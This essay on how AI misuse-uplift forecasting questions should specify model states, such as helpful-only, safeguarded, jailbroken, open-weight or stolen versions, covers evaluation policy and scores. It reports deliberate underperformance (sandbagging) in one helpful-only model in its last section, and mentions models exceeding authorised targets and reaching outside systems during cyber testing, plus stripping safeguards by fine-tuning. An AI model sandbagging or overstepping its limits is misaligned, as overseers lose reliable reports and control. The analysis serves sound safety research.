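# Which version of an AI model should a misuse-uplift forecasting question name?

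## What an uplift question asks and the states a model can be in

Forecasters answering a misuse-uplift question estimate the probability that an AI model will, by a stated date, give real help to someone attempting a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Attacks are rare and nobody wants to stage one as a test, so question writers usually tie the answer to something a laboratory can measure, most often a test score. Each score applies to one version of a model. Developers often test a version that answers nearly everything but give customers one that refuses many of the same requests, so one version can score above a question's threshold while the other scores below it.

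The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, has 322 questions on practical troubleshooting in a virology laboratory. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-fields, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post on the test's publication. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two releases of one underlying model, and lists a score of 0.58 on the test for Mythos 5.1, far above the expert baseline.

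Suppose a forecasting question reads, "Will Anthropic's next flagship model beat the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test?" The answer is yes on the published score. But ordinary customers get Fable 5.1, which has the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, Fable 5, and those safeguards still barred virology work after Anthropic loosened them in August (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). If the filters blocked 62% of the test's questions and the model scored its published 58% on the rest, the public version would score about 22.0% (0.58 × 0.38), which is below the expert average because of the refusals.

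That figure is only an illustration, but SecureBio has seen the effect in practice. On its test of knowledge about high-concern human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions but beat nearly every other model on the ones it answered. If refusals count as wrong answers, it scored below 10%. The virology question's wording gives a judge no way to decide whether it should resolve yes in such a case.

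### Uplift, proxy and resolution criterion

Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when they have an AI model, compared with the tools they would otherwise use. A trained virologist with a laboratory and a novice with a search engine start from different places, so the same model can give them very different amounts of uplift. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies the core question of any dangerous-capability test as what the model adds to what the actor already has.

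If 5% of novices complete a task with the internet alone and 20% complete it with a model as well, the uplift is 15 percentage points, or a factor of four. Researchers often report the change in odds instead. Odds are successes divided by failures, so here they rise from 5/95 to 20/80, a ratio of 4.75. The relationship between these measures depends on the starting rate. A rise from 50% to 65% is also 15 points, but only a factor of 1.3. The first case meets both a criterion of "threefold uplift" and one of "ten points of uplift", while the second meets only the points criterion.

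Uplift also depends on the task. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage laboratory work.

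Trials with people are slow and expensive, so most questions rely on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real harm, such as the virology test. Proxies differ in how closely they track the harm, and developers sometimes lose confidence in their own. Anthropic, for example, plans to drop one of its automated biology tests because it doubts that good scores mean the resulting designs would work. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a study of models with downloadable weights, uses a proxy that multiplies a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions by its accuracy on harmless ones. Removing the safeguards raises willingness but need not change accuracy.

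A forecasting question's resolution criterion is the written rule for deciding whether the answer is yes or no. A usable criterion specifies the proxy, the threshold, the deadline and the source of the result. Writers often leave out the model state.

### Eight states of one model

A model state is a version of a model, defined by its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), its safeguards, its tools and who may use it. Safeguards are all the measures meant to stop misuse. Refusal training changes the weights so that the model declines dangerous requests. A classifier is a separate filter that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Account monitoring and access limits are also outside the model.

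A developer can therefore switch off one layer and leave the others running. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, filters at the interface blocked 40% of all tasks before the model could respond, and the models refused another 20%.

| State | What someone has added or taken away | Who can get it | Who can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | The developer has trained or altered the model so that it does not refuse | The developer's staff and outside testers it admits | The same people |
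| Fully elicited model | As above, plus the tools, prompting and task-specific training that bring out its best performance | The developer's evaluation teams | The developer; rarely, an outside evaluator with permission to train the model further |
| Classifiers off, refusal training kept | The developer has switched off the filters, but the model still declines what its training taught it to decline | Selected evaluators, usually before release | Those evaluators, for as long as the developer gives them |
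| Restricted-access tier | The developer has loosened some safeguards on the same or a similar model | Vetted people and organisations | The developer, its chosen evaluators and vetted users |
| Public product | All safeguards are on | Any customer | Anyone with an account, within its usage limits |
| Jailbroken product | All safeguards are on, but an input gets past them | Anyone who finds or obtains a working jailbreak | The developer, its hired attackers and independent researchers |
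| Open-weight model with safeguards removed | A user has altered the downloaded weights so that the model stops refusing | Anyone with the files and suitable hardware | The same people |
| Stolen weights | The developer's filters, monitoring and access limits are gone; refusal training stays until the thief removes it | The thief, and whoever receives a copy | Only the developer, by testing its own copy |

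"Raw model" is a convenient term for the first two states, though in practice there is no sharp line between them. The experts who tried to misuse Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic generally used a helpful-only version with web search and research tools, which falls between a bare model and one trained for the task. Helpful-only is also a matter of degree. Anthropic found that its version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of risky biology tasks, though it judged the effect too small to change its conclusions.

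Outsiders depend on the developer for nearly all of this. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts evaluators' access into black-box (send requests, read answers), grey-box (see some of the internals) and white-box (see everything, and train the model further). A developer can offer a helpful-only model even to black-box testers, but full elicitation that includes extra training needs white-box access. Evaluators with no access before release have to use the commercial version, where safeguards can hide the upper limit of the model's capabilities and usage caps may leave too few runs for reliable statistics.

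SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with its classifiers off and its refusal training kept. OpenAI gave SecureBio two pre-release versions for a week in April 2026 and disabled the biological content filter. The later version scored 52.0% on the virology test and refused nothing. It refused far more on tasks that required it to act as an agent using software tools, including 23% of the runs on one task. Refusal training thus badly distorted the agent results but not the virology score. SecureBio also found that some answers opened with a refusal and then supplied part of the solution, so even counting refusals takes some judgement. Because the comparison figures for GPT-5.4 included its classifiers, SecureBio declined to draw conclusions about how well GPT-5.5 would refuse once released.

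Restricted-access tiers have become common in 2026, and they work in different ways. Mythos and Fable have the same weights, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in biomedical research and cybersecurity to apply for Mythos. Business customers outside the cyber vetting programme can also use Mythos 5.2 through a code-scanning product, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI has a separate model for its restricted tier. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes a system for finding and exploiting security flaws that went to a small group of vetted customers in November. Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public when it announced the model in September, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts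 access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported, so at that point Argon was available only through a restricted tier.

The public product is the easiest state to access and the least stable. When Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Constantin reported that in August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% without changing the model's name. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Someone who ran the virology test on "Fable 5" in July and again in September might well have got different scores.

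A blocked request may still get an answer. When Fable 5.2 blocks a biology question, the customer gets a reply from the older Opus 5, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic reports a score of 0.55 for Opus 5 on the virology test. A criterion would have to specify whether a reply from Opus 5 counts as Fable's answer.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safeguarded model to give help it is meant to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests. A jailbroken product is harder to specify than the other states because it depends on which jailbreaks attackers have found so far. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) concludes that tests of a safeguarded model give only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do with it.

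An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, so users can change or remove its filters and refusal training. Someone who steals a closed model's weights gains most of the same control. Bowen and colleagues add that a company that keeps an unguarded version for research gives thieves a more valuable target.

### Why "the model" is ambiguous

Even a careful developer's own document can leave it unclear which state of a model was tested. Anthropic writes in one part of the Mythos 5.1 card that all the risk evaluations used the final snapshot, the weights at the end of training. A few pages later, it writes that refusals had depressed results on several biology tests, including the group that contains the virology test, so several scores come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. The 0.58 appears under the name Mythos 5.1, with no snapshot specified. Mythos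 itself is described as having "no safeguards" in one passage and "more permissive safeguards" in another. A judge would have a hard time deciding whether 0.58 was the released model's score.

Sometimes a single report gives opposite results for the two states. In Anthropic's test of running online influence campaigns, a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 attempted the tasks but fell well short of running an operation by itself, while the fully trained model kept refusing them. The correct answer to "Did Opus 5 attempt the task?" therefore depends on which version the question means. A related problem arises with outside testers. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), his review of the next card, that the evaluator METR received an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released one. If a question's criterion cites METR's findings, it would be resolved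 using a version that the public cannot buy.

A helpful-only version of a model may not exist. Bowen and colleagues point out that a developer may train for several goals at once, including refusal. In that case, there was never a capable version that answered everything, and someone has to make one. When Bowen and colleagues tried this with Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models, further training sharply reduced refusals while accuracy on a multiple-choice chemistry test held up. This suggests that a purpose-built version can be a fair guide to what the original knows, at least for multiple-choice knowledge.

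According to the same paper, building such a version outside the usual training process brings its own security risks, which strict access rules can manage. A developer might still decide not to build one, or might build one from an early snapshot and never publish the scores. A question about "the helpful-only version" of a future model can then close with no published scores to resolve it, however capable the model is.

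## Matching the model state to the purpose of the question

People forecast misuse uplift for different reasons, and no single model state serves all of them. A ministry planning ten years of cyber defence wants early warning that a dangerous capability is coming. A police unit wants to know what a criminal can use this month. An insurer may care whether one company's filters block misuse, and an investor whether the company will delay its next release. All four could ask the same question, "Will an AI model give novices serious help with a cyberattack by the end of 2027?", but each would need the judge to look at something different.

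| What the forecaster wants to know | State to name | Evidence that fits |
|---|---|---|
| When the capability first exists anywhere | The raw model, fully elicited if possible, from any developer and whether or not it is on sale | A test of a version that does not refuse |
| What attackers can get now | The most capable state open to them: a jailbroken product, an open-weight model without its safeguards, or stolen weights | A test in which someone seriously tried to defeat the safeguards |
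| Whether safeguards work | The public product under attack, with the raw model for comparison | How often attackers succeed, and at what cost |
| Whether a developer or regulator will act | Whichever state the company's policy or the law refers to | A dated public decision |

### Early warning and the raw model

A question about when a capability first exists should name the raw model, because developers change safeguards for reasons unrelated to what the model can do. When Anthropic reduced biology blocks in August, a forecaster tracking the public version of Fable 5 could have mistaken the change for an increase in ability.

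Safeguards also fail, and in March 2025 Bowen and colleagues at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI listed several ways this can happen. Attackers find jailbreaks, and outsiders or employees may steal the weights. Some developers also sell fine-tuning, which lets customers train a model further on their own data, and researchers have repeatedly got past its moderation. In each case the attacker ends up with something close to the raw model, so the raw score is the best estimate of what the attacker can then do.

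Developers define dangerous capability by what a model can do without safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers run a version that rarely refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best available tools, to approximate what an attacker could extract. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases any model that reaches the framework's High level, so it has to run these tests before release.

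A raw model can cross a threshold without making any attacker better off. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, placed the company's Astra model at Critical, the top level for cyber capability in its framework. This meant that, "with the right tools and access", Astra could discover and exploit new security flaws in many strongly defended systems on its own. Because Astra was still unreleased, criminals gained nothing that day, and a forecast that jumped to 100% would have misled anyone who read it as a measure of current danger.

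Defenders of the raw wording may well be right that jailbreaks and thefts eventually close the gap. But how soon is uncertain, and forecasters can put a probability on it only if the wording leaves it open. The objection to the raw wording does not apply to the ministry's use of the question, since the ministry wants to know about the capability before attackers have it.

A "no" to a question about the raw model is better evidence of what attackers can do than a "yes" is. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. If that was right, no jailbreak of those models could have created such a risk, so a question about the raw models also answered the question about attackers. The "no" is still provisional. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound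 on the capabilities that may emerge in real use, because people keep finding better tools and ways of prompting.

### What attackers can reach

If only the developer can use a model, an uplift trial with volunteers measures what would happen if attackers got hold of it. That is worth knowing, but the police unit needs to know what attackers already have.

Raw results can also overstate present danger when they are measured against old tools. OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry means meaningful help to novices compared with the tools available in 2021. An attacker in 2026 can already use several years of released models, so a new one may reach the High level and still add little to what he has. OpenAI allows for this when it sets safeguards. Its advisers consider the baseline risk from other companies' models, and the company may relax its own requirements if a rival releases a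 similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. To do so, it must publicly acknowledge the change, stay more protective than the rival and judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise.

A low score from a safeguarded product may only reflect how little the tester tried. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, gives the example of unlearning, in which a developer trains a model to lose specific dangerous knowledge. An ordinary test would not detect the knowledge, but a determined attacker might recover it. If a judge resolves a question "no" because the public product refused every request, that answer depends as much on the tester's persistence as on the risk.

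That is a serious problem for any criterion about how the product behaves for customers who don't try to get around its safeguards. It matters less for a criterion about the most capable state an attacker can reach with a stated amount of effort, which is what the police unit wants. The difficulty is then measuring the effort. Under the STREAM standard, developers must at minimum report which safeguards were active in each test and whether testers tried to get around them, and disclose if the only adversarial testing used a version with weakened safeguards. For full credit, they must also describe how rigorous the attempts to get around safeguards were. A judge with such a report can at least see how testers reached a negative result.

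The choice of model state is much less debatable for open-weight models, because removing their safeguards takes so little effort. OpenAI's testing standard reflects this. If the company plans to release a model's weights, its testers should fine-tune the model as an attacker would. In the Llama 3 experiment by Bowen and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 went from refusing 80% of dangerous chemistry questions to refusing 8%, while its multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 54% to 52%.

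### The case for publishing both results

Bowen and colleagues want developers to report tests of both the raw and the safeguarded model, because either result alone can mislead. When they reviewed company reports in early 2025, few developers reported both. Google had tested only the safeguarded Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had reported on a "low-refusal" version of its Claude models without specifying how often it refused, and had published no results for the safeguarded version. Meta's public account of its weapons-related tests of Llama 3.1 consisted of one sentence, which did not make clear which version it had tested. OpenAI's report on its o1 model was the best of them, with detailed results for both versions.

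Their argument uses a grid that classifies models by whether the raw model has dangerous capabilities and whether the safeguarded model refuses dangerous requests. Each combination has consequences for the two main ways of releasing a model. A developer can publish the weights or offer access through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model the company keeps on its own computers.

| Raw model | Safeguarded model | API access | Open-weight release |
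|---|---|---|---|
| Not dangerous | Refuses | Likely safe | Likely safe, since defeating the safeguards would gain an attacker little |
| Not dangerous | Complies | May be safe, but the developer needs stronger safeguards before its next, more capable model | May be safe for the same reason |
| Dangerous | Refuses | May be safe with restrictions, if attackers cannot get round the safeguards or steal the weights | Unsafe |
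| Dangerous | Complies | Unsafe until the developer strengthens the safeguards | Unsafe |

A question writer learns most from cases where only one of the two results suggests danger. If the raw model is dangerous but the product refuses, the answer to the ministry's question is yes, while the answer to the police unit's may still be no, depending on the filters and the security of the weights. If the raw model is harmless but the product complies, a criterion such as "the model assists with at least half of dangerous requests" resolves yes even though nobody is in more danger.

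As a demonstration, the team placed four models of the time in the grid: OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite multiple-choice chemistry questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that an automated filter classed as unsafe. GPT-4o complied with about 50% of them (roughly 20 requests), and the other three models with 10–15% (roughly four to six). The sample is large enough to distinguish GPT-4o from the other three, but too small to rank those three.

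Capability was harder to measure because the team had no raw versions of the models. They instead used the roughly 400 original multiple-choice questions from the chemistry part of WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. These questions are mild enough that the models almost never refused, so each safeguarded model's score could stand in for the raw model's score. GPT-4o and o1 scored 70–75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%.

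Those scores are lower bounds, because any refusals could only have lowered them and nobody had given the models the tools or extra training of a full elicitation. A judge could accept a score above a threshold as evidence that the raw model had passed it on that test, but a score below the threshold would not establish that the model had fallen short. The bound also applies only to the test. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from helping someone in a laboratory. In the Llama experiment, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 15% on the open-ended questions both before and after the team removed most of its refusals, though Bowen and colleagues put less trust in that measure, which gave some inconsistent results.

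How the models are classified depends on how much chemistry knowledge counts as dangerous. If the threshold is 60%, GPT-4o is dangerous and compliant, while o1 is dangerous but refuses. The team suggested that the other two might be safe even as open-weight models. That seems too generous for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because its 55% was a lower bound only five points below the threshold. If the threshold is 80%, none of the four is dangerous, and GPT-4o's compliance matters as a warning about its successors. The team meant the numbers as an illustration, not a safety verdict, and all four models are now far behind the frontier.

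Bowen and colleagues give reasons to test both refusals and raw capability, even if a developer needs to show only that the raw model cannot do harm or that its safeguards are reliable. They argue that refusal tests on a harmless model reveal whether the same safeguards are likely to hold on a dangerous one, and that raw tests prepare everyone for when the safeguards fail. These reasons apply even more to forecasting than to release decisions, because forecasters are usually asking about a model that does not exist yet.

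### Whether the safeguards work

OpenAI disagrees with part of this approach. In the change log of its 2025 framework, it rejects "the flawed approach of re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model" and commits to assessing each safeguard separately. Under its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI could release only models that scored "medium" or below with safeguards on, and it set security for the weights based on the score without safeguards.

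The change log does not include reasons, but some are plausible. A product that refuses dangerous questions will score low on a capability test whether an expert would need a year or ten minutes to get past its safeguards. The test also misses protections that work after the model has answered, so a product might answer a dangerous question and still be well protected by monitoring. OpenAI recognises three grounds for believing that a malicious user will not cause severe harm: the model withstands attempts to extract help, monitoring catches the user in time, or only trusted people have access.

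The objection counts against the chemistry demonstration, which put plain requests to each model and recorded which ones complied. It counts less against the full proposal, because Bowen and colleagues also want developers to test how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards. The insurer's question should follow that part of the proposal. Its writer can reserve the capability benchmark for the raw model, where it shows how much depends on the safeguards, and judge the safeguards by a measure that accounts for attackers' effort. OpenAI lists several candidate measures, including attackers' success for a given amount of resources and the time it takes to patch a known jailbreak.

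### Whether a developer or regulator will act

For the investor, the model's state matters less than the rule that connects it to a release decision. Developers tend to assess the raw model first and the safeguarded one second. Under version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind assesses inherent risk, applies mitigations, and then assesses the residual risk before deciding whether to accept it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and EU rules, also makes release depend on residual risk. A raw model can therefore cross a threshold and still go on sale on schedule.

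OpenAI has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. In December 2025, Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg, in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*, that the company was making that assumption about its new models. A question asking whether OpenAI will treat a model as High can therefore resolve yes on a precaution, without settling whether any model has reached High.

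OpenAI acted on Astra before it formally designated the model Critical. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, cited "preliminary evidence" that the model might meet the Critical threshold. The company had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). The Critical designation followed two weeks later. With a deadline of 31 August, a question about the company's action would have resolved yes, and one about its formal finding would have resolved no. OpenAI also had a second reason to act, a July incident in which an unreleased model reached outside systems during cyber testing, so a criterion requiring a company to act because of a capability would have invited a dispute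 over motive.

Developers also change their safety policies. A 2024 question about whether an OpenAI model would score above "medium" after safeguards could no longer be resolved as written after April 2025, when the company dropped that level. By August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version, eWeek reported. In April Google DeepMind added a new tier, "tracked capability levels", to catch less extreme risks sooner. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies, so a writer has to name the company and the version, and sometimes the document. For example, OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while its 2026 governance framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident.

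Some standards are too vague to resolve a forecasting question. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch criticises the requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk because it could apply at any capability level. A question is easier to judge if it depends on a public act, such as a designation or a postponed release. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

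Official action may come well after any of this. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI judge for themselves whether a risk is acceptable, and must take immediate corrective action if they find it unacceptable, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Bowen and colleagues note that the EU AI Act also empowers authorities to evaluate models directly. A question about regulators should therefore name the authority and the action it would have to take. Otherwise, a company's correction of its own product could easily be counted as regulation.

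### One question or two

If the ministry, the police unit, the insurer and the investor had each written a question about Critical-level cyber capability at OpenAI, closing on 1 September 2026, the ministry's would have resolved yes on that day's announcement. The police unit's would have resolved no, barring an undisclosed theft, because customers could not yet use Astra. The insurer's judge would have had no public product to examine, and a default "no" would have suggested that the safeguards had failed when no outside attacker had yet faced them. The investor's question would already have resolved yes in August.

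Forecasters can use a linked pair of questions, one about the raw model and one about the version attackers can reach, with the same test, threshold and deadline. The pair is worth the extra work when the raw model is likely to cross the threshold well before attackers can reach the capability, and when someone's decision depends on that gap. For example, a government choosing between spending on weight security and on general defences needs to know whether the capability is still out of attackers' reach.

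The pair also gives forecasters a check on themselves. Attackers cannot extract an ability that the underlying model lacks, so

P(attackers reach the capability) = P(the raw model has it) × P(attackers reach it, if the raw model has it).

A forecaster who gives the attackers' version the higher probability has usually made a mistake. Published scores can be an exception because outside users sometimes get more out of a model than its developer did. Using the same tester for both versions removes most of that problem.

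One question is enough if the model is open-weight, since the two states are then nearly the same, or if the reader would act on only one of the answers. A pair of questions is a poor choice when nobody is likely to publish evidence for one of them. Among the leading American developers that Bowen and colleagues reviewed in 2025, only OpenAI, with o1, had published detailed results for both versions. For the other models, a judge would have had to resolve one question by default, and the gap between the two answers would have reflected what companies chose to publish.

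## Criteria that name the raw model

A judge can settle the ministry's early-warning question only with a published score from a version of the model that answers nearly every request. The score depends on which version the testers used, which tools they gave it and how many attempts they allowed, and a change in any of these can move the score across a question's threshold.

### How developers produce a helpful-only score

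Developers save snapshots of a model at several points during training, and testers choose one for each test. For Mythos 5.1, several scores from the experts' attempts at misuse, the uplift trials and the automated tests on known biological weapons came from the earlier helpful-only snapshot. Anthropic ran its automated tests on novel weapons on the final version.

An earlier snapshot lacks whatever the model gained in the rest of its training, while the final version may refuse. Anthropic describes its earlier snapshot as representative. It bases its overall judgement on the version it intends to release and on the trend across earlier snapshots, so one score from the card gives a forecaster only part of the evidence behind that judgement.

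Even a helpful-only version sometimes refuses. If a model scores s on a test while refusing a share r of the questions, and would have done as well on those as on the rest, it would have scored s/(1 − r) without refusals. For example, a model that scores 0.79 while refusing 5% of the questions would have reached about 0.83. This matters on Anthropic's two long virology tasks, where the company treats a score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one task and 0.87 on the other, so a slightly higher refusal rate could have put the first result below 0.80.

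Testers also decide what to add to the model. Besides search and research tools, Anthropic's expert participants generally had extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it answers. In a separate exercise, the company and Frontier Design Group gave five biologists 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease, and paired each with a specialist in language models. The teams with plant-disease experts scored only slightly higher than the generalists, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. The language-model specialists may explain much of that result, and a lone attacker would not have their help.

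### What the system cards disclose

Anthropic usually states which version it tested, though its Mythos 5.1 card contradicts itself about which snapshot the biology tests used. In its card for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, Anthropic says it tested the model as a software agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production. For its test of online influence campaigns, it used a helpful-only variant "with reduced safety training". A reader who took both to mean "without safeguards" would be comparing results from different model states.

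Comparisons between models are harder to interpret. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 previously published software flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5 "with safeguards disabled" rediscovered 81.3%, according to Help Net Security. The quoted phrase applies only to Opus 5.5. Mythos has looser safeguards than the public product but still has some, so a judge would need to know whether they were on during the test before using 89.6% as a raw score.

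OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, has a similar gap. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards" went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and that Astra did so in none. The sentence does not make clear whether Astra also ran without those safeguards. The opening summary also gives Astra 100% on ExploitBench, a test of cyber skills, without naming a model state.

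OpenAI's testing framework calls for a version that rarely refuses, but this general rule doesn't establish which version testers ran on a particular day. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, separates the biological tests that the company uses to assess its High threshold from those it uses for Critical, and lists other tests as informational. A question writer can avoid a dispute over whether a score bore on the threshold by naming a test from the relevant group, but still has to specify the model version.

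Google tested only safeguarded versions of Gemini 1.5, so question writers should not assume that a Google score comes from a raw model. They can require the company to state which version it tested, and say in advance how the question will resolve if it doesn't.

### A score is a minimum

Under-elicitation is the gap between what testers got out of a model and what it could have done with better tools, prompting or training. A test score is therefore only a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

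The size of the shortfall is hard to judge because small changes in method alter the results. Anthropic recently updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test to support newer models' thinking settings. Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, while Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59 on the new one. A question asking which model would score higher would have had opposite answers on the two versions. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, which is reasonable for its own risk judgement but doesn't help someone whose question depends on the ranking.

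People also get different amounts of help from the same model. Anthropic's experts rated the uplift from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biology experts gave a median of 2. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. A criterion that requires "an expert rating of 3" could resolve either way on these results, depending on whether the judge uses the median or the highest rating. The highest rating is more informative for early warning, since one capable user is enough to show that the help is available. But one generous rater could also produce a high rating, so a question writer might require two experts to reach the threshold.

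The number of attempts matters most when an attacker can tell which attempt worked. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.3 and k = 5, that is about 83%. But an average score of 30% can also mean that the model always solves three problems in ten and never solves the others, in which case more tries add nothing. A model that averages 30% on one attempt could therefore solve anywhere from 30% to 83% of the problems within five. Someone testing a software exploit usually learns at once whether it worked, so the best of several attempts is a fair measure of cyber capability. A novice asking for laboratory advice often can't tell which of five answers is correct, so the average is a better measure in that case.

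A score can overstate a model's ability, so it is not always a minimum. A model can pass a threshold by chance when testers do few runs, or because the grader is lenient. Anthropic acknowledges that the automatic grading in one of its biology tests may pass some designs that would not work and reject some that might, so a high score on that test is weak evidence even of a minimum. A criterion can reduce the risk from chance by requiring the lower end of the published confidence interval to clear the threshold, although this makes the question more likely to resolve "yes" late.

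Forecasters also have to allow for tests that nobody runs. For a raw-model question,

P(the question resolves yes) ≈ P(the model has the ability) × P(someone tests a raw version and publishes the score, given the ability) × P(the score clears the threshold, given both).

With illustrative values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, the forecast is about 50%. A reader who took that as the probability that the ability exists would underestimate it by about 30 points.

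### What effort a criterion can demand

Question writers can raise the last of those probabilities by requiring testers to make a minimum effort, but each added requirement lowers the middle one because fewer published tests will qualify.

| Requirement | Possible wording | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | "with web search and the software that the task normally requires" | Developers describe tools in broad terms such as "research tools" |
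| Attempts | "the average of at least five runs per question", or "the best of ten attempts" for tasks where success is obvious | Developers may publish the average without the number of runs |
| Task-specific training | "after further training on similar tasks" | Only the developer or an evaluator with white-box access can do this to a closed model |
| Expert prompting | "by testers who include a specialist in the subject and someone experienced in using language models" | A judge can check the testers' job titles but not their skill |

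Tools and attempts are the easiest to require because developers often have this information already. The case for requiring expert prompting is also strong. Anthropic's science fellows, who tried to plan an attack with Mythos 5.1, reported that they needed their subject knowledge to ask questions that drew out useful information. Testers without that knowledge would have understated what an expert attacker could get, though their results might have been a fair guide to what a novice could get.

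Task-specific training comes closest to full elicitation, and developers have sometimes used it, as OpenAI did when it trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to maximise their dangerous abilities before release. Requiring it of every closed model would leave many questions without a qualifying score. A writer can instead accept either a helpful-only or a fully elicited version, and ask the judge to record which one produced the score. This works because a model that reaches the threshold on the weaker test has still reached it. A "no" then means that no qualifying test reached the threshold, and the writer should put this in the question's title if the forecast is for readers outside the field.

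Developers also decide which tests to run. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials and other expensive work for models that don't advance the frontier. A question about a named mid-range model can therefore lack a score to resolve it because the developer expected an uninteresting result. A question about "any model released by the company" avoids this problem.

### Helpful-only versions are not neutral copies

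Researchers who examined five helpful-only models in 2026 found that they differed from the normal versions in more than their willingness to answer. The usual case for testing helpful-only models assumes that this is the only difference. Three of the five were Claude models (Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5), and two were open-weight Qwen models.

The finding most relevant to test scores is about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The researchers gave the models simple arithmetic problems and a document suggesting that a high score would interfere with a goal. The instructions gave the model that goal in one setting and no goal in the other. When it had a goal, the helpful-only Opus 4.5 underperformed much more often than the normal Opus 4.5. The other helpful-only models underperformed less often than their normal counterparts or about as often.

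In their written reasoning, the normal Opus version often identified the exercise as a test and rejected its premise, while the helpful-only version explicitly put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy. Part of the gap between them may therefore come from the normal version recognising the test, and it might behave differently when it doesn't recognise one.

This result is far from showing that helpful-only scores in biology are too low. The problems were arithmetic, and the researchers designed the test so that the goal conflicted with the score, unlike in an ordinary benchmark. Only one model showed the large gap. Outsiders don't know how Anthropic trained its helpful-only versions, so they can't tell whether the gap came from something specific to Opus 4.5 or is a general risk of removing refusals.

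The researchers found that such problems can arise from the way a model is made helpful-only. Versions they trained simply to comply showed many of the same problems, including unsolicited dangerous suggestions. Teaching the models a consistent character reduced most of them, but versions also trained on synthetic documents describing that character underperformed on purpose more often and occasionally cited a goal that nobody had given them.

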